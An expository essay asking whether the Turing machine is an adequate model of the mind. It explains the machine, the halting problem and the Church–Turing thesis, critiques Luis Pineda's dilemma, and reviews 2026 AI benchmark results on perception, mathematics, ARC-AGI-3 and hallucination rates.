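# Is the Turing machine an adequate model of the mind, or must the idea of computing change?

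## The Turing machine and the idea that the mind computes

Computationalism is the view that cognition is a kind of computation. Much of cognitive science is based on it, and the field has relied on the Turing machine, an abstract device that the English mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, to define exactly what computing is. The computer scientist Luis Pineda argues that this definition fails to capture perception, thought, language and consciousness. If Pineda is right, researchers can stop explaining the mind as computation and use computers only as modelling tools, or they can extend the Turing machine into something broader. Otherwise, they can leave the machine as it is. Which option is reasonable depends a good deal on what the machine can do and on what people have mistakenly thought the theorems about it prove.

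### How the machine works

A Turing machine has a tape, a head and a finite table of rules. The tape is an unbounded row of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet that includes a blank. The head sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, which act as a small memory separate from the tape. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland points out that a state can record whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1. Each rule covers one combination of state and symbol, and specifies the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move the head one cell left, move it one cell right, or halt. The table is a function δ(q, x) = (y, r, a), where q is the current state, x the symbol under the head, y the symbol that replaces it, r the next state and a the action.

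A Turing machine can add one to a binary number using two states. In *seek*, the head moves right until it passes the last digit. In *carry*, it moves back left, changing each 1 to 0 until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it replaces with a 1.

| State | Reads | Writes | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | move right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | move right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | move left | carry |
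| carry | 1 | 0 | move left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | halt | none |
| carry | blank | 1 | halt | none |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, with the head over the leftmost digit and the machine in *seek*. For four steps the head passes over the digits without changing them. At step five it reads the blank after the number, moves back onto the last 1 and goes into *carry*. Step six turns that 1 into a 0, so the tape reads 1010. Step seven does the same to the next 1, which gives 1000. At step eight the head reads a 0, writes a 1 and halts, and the tape reads 1100, or twelve. If the input were 111, the head would move past the leftmost digit while carrying and write a 1 on the blank there, giving 1000. The machine takes at most 2n + 2 steps for a number of n digits. Someone who had never heard of binary notation could carry out every step by following the table.

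A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any argument for which the function is defined, produces its value after finitely many steps. The table above shows that n + 1 is computable. Addition, multiplication and the function that gives the nth digit of π are also computable.

Since a table of rules is finite, one can code it as a string of symbols and put it on a tape. Turing showed that there is a universal machine which, given the coded table of any other machine and an input, does what that machine would do with the input. A universal machine can be simple. Copeland cites one by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with four symbols and 28 instructions. Modern computers use the same idea, since one can make them do something new by changing the program in memory without changing the wiring.

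### The halting problem

Each Turing machine's table can be coded as a finite string, and the finite strings can be listed in order, so the machines can be listed too. Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets shows that the functions on the whole numbers are too numerous to list in this way, so most of them have no machine that computes them. One such function comes from the halting problem, which is to tell, for any machine and any input, whether that machine eventually halts on that input. A machine whose only rule is to move right on a blank tape, for example, never halts.

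Suppose a Turing machine H solved the halting problem. Given the code of a machine M and an input x, H would always finish, leaving a 1 if M halts on x and a 0 if M runs for ever. One could then use H to build another machine, D, which copies the code of a machine M and runs H on the two copies to find out whether M halts when its input is its own code. D then loops for ever if the result is 1 and halts if it is 0.

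D is an ordinary Turing machine, so it has a code, and one can give D its own code as input. If D halts on it, then H must have returned 1, in which case D loops. If D does not halt on it, then H must have returned 0, in which case D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), traces the halting problem to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, though textbooks usually credit Turing. Turing's 1936 paper dealt with closely related problems, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. No single Turing machine can correctly determine, in every case, whether a program halts. Some cases can still be settled. The adding machine clearly always halts, and a universal machine can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. The proof also covers only Turing machines,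 so it leaves open whether some quite different device could compute the halting function.

### The Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to do arithmetic by rote. Thousands of them worked in business and government, and Turing's machine was an idealised description of one. Logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil and no insight. According to the Church–Turing thesis, whatever a person can calculate by such a method, a Turing machine can calculate too. The American logician Alonzo Church put forward an equivalent thesis in the same year, using a different formalism.

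Turing argued that a machine can carry out any calculation a human clerk can by considering how the clerk works. The clerk can distinguish only so many symbols, take in only so many squares of paper at a glance, and shift attention only so far at a time. The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on the clerk's "state of mind", and only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. A Turing machine can match each of these features, though it may need several small steps where the clerk takes one. Turing also proposed replacing the state of mind with a written note, to answer the worry that a state of mind is richer than a mechanical setting. A clerk who stops after every step could leave instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note, and a machine can store such a note.

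Other evidence is that Church, Turing, Emil Post and several later logicians defined calculability in very different ways, yet every definition picked out the same functions. This agreement is impressive but not conclusive, because the definitions might all share one systematic error, as the logician Georg Kreisel objected. The analysis of the clerk seems to provide stronger support. Turing did not think it was a proof, and described the status of a closely related thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition". Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's account of mechanical procedure but objected that the mind keeps developing as it is used, so the number of its states need not stay finite. This objection matters more for thinking in general, which Turing's analysis does not cover, than for rote arithmetic.

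### Stronger claims that go by the same name

Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the thesis of 1936 from several later claims that are often given the same name. One is that no machine can generate a function that effective methods cannot compute. This is false if "machine" includes anything that can be consistently described, because a device that did each step in half the time of the one before would finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could determine whether any given program halts. Whether the claim holds for machines that obey the actual laws of physics is an open question. The agreement among Church, Turing and Post does not help settle it, because they were all analysing what a person can do by rote.

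Another claim is that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. The philosopher John Searle, otherwise a critic of computationalism, thought in 1992 that this followed trivially from "Church's thesis". He reasoned that a computer can simulate anything one can describe precisely as a set of steps. Copeland objects that neither Church nor Turing held such a thesis. Whether a Turing machine can simulate a brain depends on what brains are like. If some quantity in the brain varies continuously and its exact value matters, a machine restricted to finite strings may be unable to simulate it.

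The broadest claim, often called the physical Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. Turing's student Robin Gandy had partly supported the thesis in 1980 with a proof covering discrete, deterministic devices whose parts have a minimum size and whose signals have a maximum speed, including devices with many parts working at once. The proof does not cover continuous systems. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying the standard wave equation can start from a computable state and evolve in a way no Turing machine can compute. Nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible, so the thesis may be true, but it needs evidence from physics.

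### The Church–Turing fallacy

These distinctions matter because people have used the thesis to argue that the mind computes. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, follows Copeland in calling one such argument the Church–Turing fallacy. It holds that the brain is a mechanism, that Church and Turing showed what mechanisms can do, and that the brain's workings must therefore be computations, or at least something a Turing machine can simulate. John von Neumann came close to this argument in 1951. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a computer with enough memory and time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. The halting function is a counterexample, because it follows a definite rule but no Turing machine can compute it.

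Piccinini accepts that if the thesis is true and the brain computes, in the ordinary sense of calculating by a procedure, then it computes only Turing-computable functions. But this assumes that the brain computes, which computationalists need to show. A modest physical version of the thesis holds that every function a *computing* mechanism generates is Turing-computable. Piccinini finds this plausible for brains, which are small and have no obvious access to the exotic physics that designs for stronger machines rely on. This version also leaves open whether the brain is a computing mechanism at all.

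A bold version of the Church-Turing thesis covers every physical system, including the brain. Piccinini thinks this version is false, since genuinely random processes violate it and the continuous quantities of physics do not map directly onto Turing-computable functions. Even a repaired version would do little for computationalism. It would apply to stomachs and weather as much as to brains, whereas computationalism was meant to find what is special about mental processes. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the argument, since a Turing machine could reproduce the brain's inputs and outputs even if the brain does not produce its outputs by computing.

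Daniel Dennett argued, more subtly, that a psychological theory should not explain intelligence by positing smaller intelligent parts. Its most basic operations must therefore require no intelligence, and Dennett thought these were just the operations the Church–Turing thesis covers. Piccinini accepts the ban on unexplained intelligence. But a theory can satisfy it by describing mechanisms that follow no procedure, much as physiologists explain digestion without supposing that the stomach carries out instructions. This does not refute computationalism, which remains one empirical hypothesis about the brain among others, but the mathematics of 1936 gives it no special support.

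### How the machine became a model of mind

Turing thought intelligence required more than following rules. In a 1948 report he wrote that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence", and proposed studying the remaining ingredient, initiative, in people and trying to copy it in machines. Two years later he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. By then Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons as computing devices, equal in power to a Turing machine if given a tape.

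The philosopher Hilary Putnam took the comparison further in papers of 1960 and 1961. He suggested that a mental state, like a state in a machine table, is defined by how it responds to inputs, what it leads to, and how it connects with other states. On this view, called functionalism, what a state is made of hardly matters, just as the *carry* state above could be a setting of gears or a line in a clerk's notebook. Jerry Fodor added that thoughts are sentences in an inner "language of thought", and that thinking transforms them according to their form, as a Turing machine transforms strings. This would help explain why people can keep thinking new thoughts by recombining parts of old ones.

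Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, made the strongest claim. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that a system that manipulates symbols in the right way has everything it needs for general intelligent action, and that nothing can act with general intelligence without such a system. Copeland explains that a physical symbol system is in effect a universal Turing machine built in the real world, with a memory that is finite but large enough for practical purposes. Newell argued that since a universal system can become any other system, it can become an intelligent one. This argument works only if a Turing machine can simulate everything an intelligent system does. Newell attributed that premise to the work of Church and Turing, which does not contain it. The hypothesis could still be true, but Newell's argument doesn't support it.

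Both Newell and the neuroscientist David Marr thought that one should describe a computing system at several levels. Newell's levels run from the physical device through circuits, logic and the symbols of a program up to the knowledge level. At the knowledge level, one leaves out the program and explains what a system does by its knowledge and goals, assuming that it will do whatever it knows will serve those goals. For example, one can explain a chess program's move by saying that it knew its queen was under attack, without looking at any code.

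Marr's scheme has three levels. For the adding machine, the "computational" level specifies the function, n + 1, and the purpose of computing it. The algorithmic level covers the binary notation and the procedure for carrying. The implementation level covers the physical means, such as pencil and paper, relays or neurons. A machine that recorded numbers as rows of strokes and added a stroke would compute the same function by a different algorithm. Results like the halting theorem concern the function rather than the particular algorithm used to compute it, so two systems can be equivalent in Turing's sense but use very different algorithms. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, extend the scheme to five levels, the highest of which covers an organism together with its environment, and sort theories of consciousness by the level that each treats as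 critical.

### Three kinds of limit

One objection to the Turing machine as a model of the mind is that it cannot compute some functions, the standard example being the halting function. More time or memory would not help, because the proof sets no limit on either. To use this objection against computationalism, one would have to show that people, or brains, compute some function that no Turing machine can.

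The complaint may instead be about time, since a method that works in principle can take too long to be useful. One example is the truth-table test for whether a formula of propositional logic is true however "true" and "false" are assigned to its variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ rows to check. A hundred variables give about 10³⁰ rows, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, examine the usual standard for which problems are tractable, which goes back to papers by Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds in 1965. A problem is tractable by this standard if a Turing machine can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The adding machine, which takes 2n + 2 steps, easily meets it. Whether any method can decide every propositional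 formula in polynomial time is the open question of P versus NP. The standard is rough, since it counts an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as tractable, though Ladha and colleagues reply that the problems people care about mostly have small exponents.

Inferring how long a brain needs to solve a problem from how long a Turing machine needs also depends on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that no physical device is more than polynomially faster than a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an empirical hypothesis that quantum computers may refute.

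The objection may instead be that computing is the wrong kind of process, however much it can calculate and however efficiently. A computer could simulate the chemistry of digesting a pizza in any amount of detail without digesting any pizza. Searle holds that a program can likewise simulate understanding without having any. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A machine that simulates a clerk adding one to the binary number 1011 produces the actual sum, 1100, and computationalists bet that thinking is more like addition than digestion.

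## The dilemma and the argument that leads to it

Pineda, who works at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, objects mainly that what a Turing machine does is the wrong kind of process to make a mind. Pineda (2019), in *The Mode of Computing*, a preprint, argued from this that cognitive science faces a dilemma. Pineda (2024), in *The mode of computing*, the heavily revised version in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*, put the dilemma in almost the same words but was much less sure that the mind computes at all. Neither version numbers its steps, but one can set out the argument like this:

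1. A Turing machine transforms symbols but does not interpret them. People supply the meaning.
2. Connectionists offered neural networks as an alternative to the Turing machine, but the networks run as ordinary programs on ordinary computers, so they are Turing machines too.
3. Embodied and enactive approaches, which explain cognition through the body and its dealings with the world, reject the Turing machine but propose no other computing engine.
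4. The mental competence of AI remains far below that of people, and of animals with developed nervous systems.
5. So cognitive science must either give up the computing paradigm and use computers only as modelling tools, or extend the Turing machine.

Premise 1 identifies a defect, and premises 2 and 3 state that the best-known alternatives have not repaired it. Premise 4 is evidence that the defect matters in practice. The argument also assumes that minds interpret. Pineda thinks communication makes this clear, since a speaker puts a thought into sounds and a listener recovers the thought from them.

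### Symbols and interpreters

When the machine described earlier turns 1011 into 1100, someone who reads the tape in binary sees eleven become twelve, but someone who reads it in decimal sees 1,011 become 1,100, which is not adding one. The table of rules is the same in both cases and doesn't refer to numbers. Pineda's own example is the string 111, which is three in tally marks, seven in binary and a hundred and eleven in decimal. The user also has to know where on the tape the answer starts and in which direction to read it. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, used the positions of gears as digits. Pineda compares the gears to the hands of a clock, which people read as the time although the clock has no concept of time.

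Pineda concludes that a computation always involves an interpreter as well as a device. The two are separate in digital computers, but natural computing, if brains do it, would combine them in one agent. Pineda argues that if a mechanism could compute with nobody to interpret it, then stomachs, thermostats and the whole universe would count as computers, and the word "computer" would mean very little. This doesn't follow, because one could instead require that a computer have the function of transforming strings of symbols by a rule, which excludes stomachs without mentioning an interpreter.

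Pineda (2025), in *Representation and Interpretation in Artificial and Natural Computing*, uses the same point against Fodor's theory that thoughts are sentences in a language of thought. If these sentences interpret themselves, the theory has not explained meaning. If another computing process interprets them, part of the mind's computing happens outside the Turing machine. A defender of Fodor could reply that a mental sentence gets its meaning from its causes and effects, so nothing has to read it. Theorems about which functions are computable can't settle whether that reply works, because it is a claim about meaning.

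### The connectionist challenge

Rogers and McClelland (2014) recount that from the late 1950s through the 1970s, cognitive psychologists mostly treated the mind as a discrete symbol processor, similar to a Turing machine. The best-known challenge to this view came in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In an early chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked what makes people smarter than machines. People were neither quicker nor more precise than machines, but they were far better at perceiving objects in natural scenes, understanding language and retrieving what they needed from memory. The classic answer in AI was that machines lacked the right software, but connectionists thought the problem was the architecture.

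A connectionist network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. The units can all work at once. The network learns by adjusting the weights, so nobody has to write down the rule it ends up following.

Networks can also use distributed representations, in which each concept involves many units and each unit contributes to many concepts. In a Turing machine, as Pineda describes it, each basic concept has its own region of memory. Suppose that activity in units 1, 2 and 5 represents dogs, and activity in units 1, 2 and 6 represents wolves. If the network learns that dogs have sharp teeth, most of the change affects units that also represent wolves, so the network will tend to generalise the fact to wolves. If it learns that dogs fetch sticks, it may wrongly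 generalise that too. Both generalisations come from the shared units, and both look rather like human reasoning.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, replied that the two camps agreed that mental representations exist, but that only the classical, symbolic camp held that they have parts that combine. This matters because thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts are sentences in a mental language, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. But a network that stores each thought as one unstructured pattern could learn the first without being able to think the second.

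*Systematicity redux* presents this challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building a language of thought out of units is no alternative to the language of thought. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that those networks merely implement symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* rejects the dilemma. It says that the dilemma comes from a misunderstanding that also motivates the language of thought hypothesis.

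### Is a simulated network a Turing machine?

Pineda objects to networks for a different reason than Fodor and Pylyshyn do. In practice, researchers write a network as matrices of numbers and run it on a digital computer, where each number has its own place in memory, so Pineda calls the overlap between concepts "only simulated but not actual". Mathematicians have shown that a recurrent network, one whose signals can loop back, can compute anything a Turing machine can. Pineda says that the psychologist David Rumelhart claimed in 1986 that networks were more powerful than Turing machines, and that this claim fails.

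Pineda is right about which functions these networks compute. If a digital computer can run a network, a Turing machine can compute whatever the network computes. But this does not make the two the same model of the mind. The computer that runs the simulation is not part of the theory, and psychologists also care about which algorithm computes the function. If memories overlap in the way connectionists propose, similar memories should interfere with each other, and damage to a few units should blur many memories without erasing any. Researchers can test these predictions in people.

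Even Fodor and Pylyshyn, who opposed connectionism, distinguished a network from the computer that runs it. They noted that researchers explored networks by implementing them on computers, but still described the networks' processing as strikingly unlike that of conventional machines. Their argument about implementation also works against premise 2. If a network that merely implements a language of thought adds nothing to an explanation of cognition, then neither does a Turing machine that merely implements a network, and the network is the theory to evaluate.

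Pineda also accepts that engineers could build networks from neuromorphic processors, which imitate neurons physically and need not manipulate symbols. Premise 2 would then imply that the same trained network is a Turing machine when it runs on a laptop but a rival to the Turing machine when it runs on a neuromorphic chip, even though its predictions about people would be identical. This seems an odd way to classify theories of the mind. The hardware could matter if experience depended on physical overlap between stored concepts, but Pineda gives no evidence that it does. This objection does not affect the weaker claim that if Turing machines lack an interpreter, simulating a network on one does not provide it. That claim depends entirely on premise 1.

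### Bodies without engines

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published an approach he called "intelligence without representation". His robots connected sensors to motors without relying on an inner description of the world. Enactivists locate cognition in the way an organism maintains itself and interacts with its surroundings. Pineda thinks such approaches can produce insight but leave out cognitive science's original question of what information-processing engine causes mental phenomena. Pineda therefore groups them with neuroscience, linguistics and anthropology as disciplines that describe the mind from outside the computing paradigm.

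Premise 3 describes enactivism fairly but is a weak criticism of it. Enactivists propose no computing engine because they think there isn't one. They have already given up the computing paradigm, and whether they were right depends on how well they can explain cognition without it.

Their models, however, depart less from Turing than one might expect. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) discuss Bittorio, a toy system from the early enactive literature. Bittorio is a ring of cells that change state by a simple rule, and it responds differently to odd and even sequences of outside disturbances. Its inventors used it to illustrate how a system can pick out features of its world without representing them. A Turing machine can simulate Bittorio exactly, so one can deny that the brain is a computer while using only computable models.

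### What AI's competence could show

Pineda wrote in 2019 that the mental competence of the most sophisticated programs and robots was "very limited", and kept the remark in the 2024 article. AI has improved enormously since, but premise 4 has a problem however well AI does on tests. Existing programs are a tiny sample of what a Turing machine can run, and their failures might come from the limits of Turing machines or from poor programs, too little data or slow hardware.

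Success would not refute premise 1 either if Searle is right, as Pineda believes, that a robot could behave exactly like a person and still have no understanding or experience. Premise 4 is about whether Turing machines can match what people do, while the main complaint is about whether they mean anything by it. The 2024 article is rightly cautious and says only that the computational view of the mind may have limits as an explanation.

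### What each choice involves

Scientists who give up the computing paradigm can still write computer models of memory or vision. They would treat these models as meteorologists treat a model of a storm, as a description of something that happens whether or not anyone models it. They would have to find the causes of thought in something other than computation, perhaps in the dynamics of the brain and body. Pineda adds that the mind would then hold no internal representations. This claim is stronger than it needs to be, because a brain might contain something like a map without performing computations on it.

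Scientists who extend the Turing machine have more to explain. Pineda uses "mode of computing" for any process that turns the representation of an input into the representation of an output. Pineda's examples include the algorithmic mode and analog and quantum devices. A mode of natural computing would sit just above the brain's circuits and just below the level of meaning. To characterise it, these scientists would have to say what code the brain uses, what operations it performs on that code, and why those operations amount to interpreting something.

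An extended machine might not have to compute any new functions. Pineda's proposal, relational-indeterminate computing, adds chance and overlapping storage. In a later revision of the preprint, Pineda suggested that the mind might compute functions that no Turing machine can. The published article no longer includes that clause but still allows that natural computing might refute the Church–Turing thesis or limit its scope, and the 2025 paper raises the possibility again. None of the three texts gives an example of such a function.

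A more serious difficulty is that, according to Pineda, putting any artificial mode of computing into a body does not by itself give the machine's states meaning. If so, a machine with randomness, parallel processing or even the ability to solve the halting problem would have the same defect as the Turing machine. An extension would answer premise 1 only if it included interpretation, and nobody knows how to build that in.

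### Pineda's position and the ether

The 2019 preprint assumed that brains compute and asked how. By the 2024 article, Pineda had come to think that scientists will not know whether the mind computes until they find the mode of natural computing. Pineda thinks finding it would also solve the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience. If no such mode exists, the mind is not a computational process. Until the question is settled, computing "has no explanatory power in cognition", and scientists could stop talking about it, just as they stopped talking about the ether.

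The ether was the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves must travel through. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through it and found none, and in 1905 Albert Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary. By contrast, no experiment has failed to find computing where computationalism required it, and no rival theory explains the same things without it. The comparison is more useful as a warning that a concept can seem indispensable for decades without referring to anything.

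Pineda's claim that computing explains *nothing* about cognition also seems too strong. A model of mental arithmetic that predicts which sums people find slow and which mistakes they make would explain something about how people do arithmetic, even if it left consciousness a mystery. Pineda can deny this only by requiring every explanation of cognition to cover interpretation and experience as well. No current theory meets that standard. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find that even the strictest form of enactivism, which does away with inner meaning in simple organisms, does not explain experience. So the standard does not favor giving up the computing paradigm.

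### Are there only two choices?

A computationalist can also keep the Turing machine as it is by rejecting one of the premises. The most likely candidate is premise 1, which they could reject by arguing that a Turing machine could interpret. Pineda's two choices are exhaustive only for people who already accept that the Turing machine is an inadequate model of the mind.

Even they need not give the same answer for the whole mind. Pineda allows that some parts of the brain may control things without computing, as a thermostat does. The 2019 preprint suggested that language might use a symbolic mode close to the Turing machine while mental images use a different mode. Someone could therefore keep the Turing machine as a model of deliberate reasoning, extend it for memory, and explain balance and breathing without computing.

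Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands reject the choice for another reason. Like Piccinini, they distinguish a system that a computable model can describe from one that carries out a computation. In their view, cognitive science has long treated the Church–Turing thesis as a boundary on cognition, and so risks "mistaking formal describability for physical reality". They suggest that asking whether living things are weaker or stronger than Turing machines is part of the problem, since both answers assume that cognition is some form of computing.

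This distinction reveals a gap in Pineda's dilemma. To give up the computing paradigm and keep computers as modelling tools, one has to assume that computers can model the brain well enough. But perhaps the brain does not compute and no computable model fully captures it either. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conjecture that organisms exploit some physical process that no algorithm describes. They think the influence of this process would have to be very small, because an organism with unreliable mechanisms would break down.

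Their evidence for this is thin. They describe robot controllers that researchers evolved directly on a chip of transistors. The controllers relied on physical quirks of the silicon, and worked much worse when the researchers moved them to another part of the same chip. Attempts to write an equivalent algorithm failed. This shows that a tidy program can leave out what a physical device is doing, but the lack of a known algorithm doesn't show that none exists. They also argue that if every cognitive process is computable, nobody really makes decisions, because earlier causes fix each step. But something can be fixed without being computable, as the halting function is, so a brain that obeyed fixed but uncomputable laws would have no more room to decide than a computer has.

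Their warning is sound, though, and it also applies in the other direction. A model can have an uncomputable solution even if nothing in nature is uncomputable, and Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated undecidability outside mathematics.

Different evidence bears on each step of Pineda's argument:

| Step | What it depends on | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turing machines do not interpret | Whether the right program would be enough for meaning or experience | Whether running a program amounts to understanding or experience |
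| 2. Networks are Turing machines | Whether a different physical process makes a different kind of computer | Analog, interactive and hypercomputing machines |
| 3. Embodied approaches offer no engine | Whether a theory of cognition needs one | Explaining the mind without computation |
| 4. AI's competence is far below ours | What current systems can do, and why they fail | What the failures and successes of current AI show |
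| 5. The machine needs extending, if the paradigm is to survive | Whether people compute more functions than it can | Whether people can do what no Turing machine can |
| | Whether thinking would take it too long | Whether thinking is too costly or too open-ended to compute |
| | Whether Pineda's extension does better | Relational-indeterminate computing |
| 5. There is no third choice | Whether the unmodified machine can answer the objections | The case for keeping the Turing machine |

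## What the failures and successes of current AI show

Pineda's fourth premise is that AI remains far less mentally competent than people and animals with developed nervous systems. Pineda also repeats a complaint connectionists made in the 1980s, that symbolic systems had failed to model perception, memory, language and thought. By late 2026, the fourth premise is false for much abstract thought and only partly true for perception and practical work. None of the tests below involves moving a body, so they leave the comparison with animals mostly open.

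### Seeing and counting

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that people find easy and AI models get wrong. One comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team kept a question only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four tries, and at least three of four people got it right with pen and paper. Each remaining question has three variants with different names, layouts or details, making 136 families of four, or 544 questions in all. Eighteen models, most of them newer than the questions, answered every question six times without tools.

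The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while the people scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions. So the best models now do better than a typical individual on questions the team chose because earlier models failed them. The comparison is rough, since nobody tested people on the variants, but the models' scores are hard to reconcile with "very limited" competence.

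Kelly and colleagues were more interested in reliability. Their strictest measure credits a model for a family only if it is right in all sixteen attempts, four at each question. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, managed this for 92.4% of families, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest model managed 18.6%. Because small error rates add up quickly on this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. These figures should worry anyone who wants to automate a job, but there are no comparable figures for people. If people made independent slips at the rate above, they would get four questions in a row right only about 68% of the time.

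Mistakes about images made up 73% of the wrong answers. Most often a model misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. In another 8% of wrong attempts, the model missed a changed detail in a well-known puzzle and gave the stock answer, or accepted a false premise. People made such mistakes too; when one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

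Overall, though, people and models had nearly opposite difficulties. In the team's larger initial pool of questions, people scored 76% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 84% on visual ones. Models scored 98% and 83% on the corresponding questions in the final set. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, so the models are evidently not just weaker versions of people.

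### Proving theorems and learning games

AI is now very good at mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions both this proof and one by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

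These proofs do not extend what Turing machines can compute. A Turing machine can find a formal proof of any theorem that has one by listing every finite string of symbols in order and checking each line by line, though this search may take too long to be useful. Programs can now find some of these proofs in a useful amount of time. Gödel's theorem raises a separate question about truths that a given formal system cannot prove.

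Mathematics may reward knowledge of what other people have written. The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the system has to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. Faisal reports that the winning team in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the competition's private questions, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are small and come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

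In the spring of 2026, AI models could barely play these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of the time. The organisation reviewed 160 replays and found three common types of failure. In one, the model worked out an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. A critic of the Turing machine could reasonably have taken this as a sign that something basic was missing.

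Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came from how the test was run. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe their surprise at the score, since the model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. They found that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from only its recent moves and some brief notes. When they kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

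Later models did much better under both conditions. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol below are for the public games, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal's account of the December results.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
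| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This suggests that it did not rely on endless trial and error, which would have been less impressive. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It does not regard the result as general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. Its next test, due in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas.

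### Knowing one's limits and doing a job

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question can usually say so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in AI models with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model loses points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance, so one that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one when the firm launched the test.

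Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on questions that it fails to answer correctly. In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate does not mean that a model can answer many questions correctly, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly everything. In September the lowest rate, 1%, went to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. All these models run on digital computers, so the Turing machine cannot explain why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another. The difference must come from how the companies designed and trained them.

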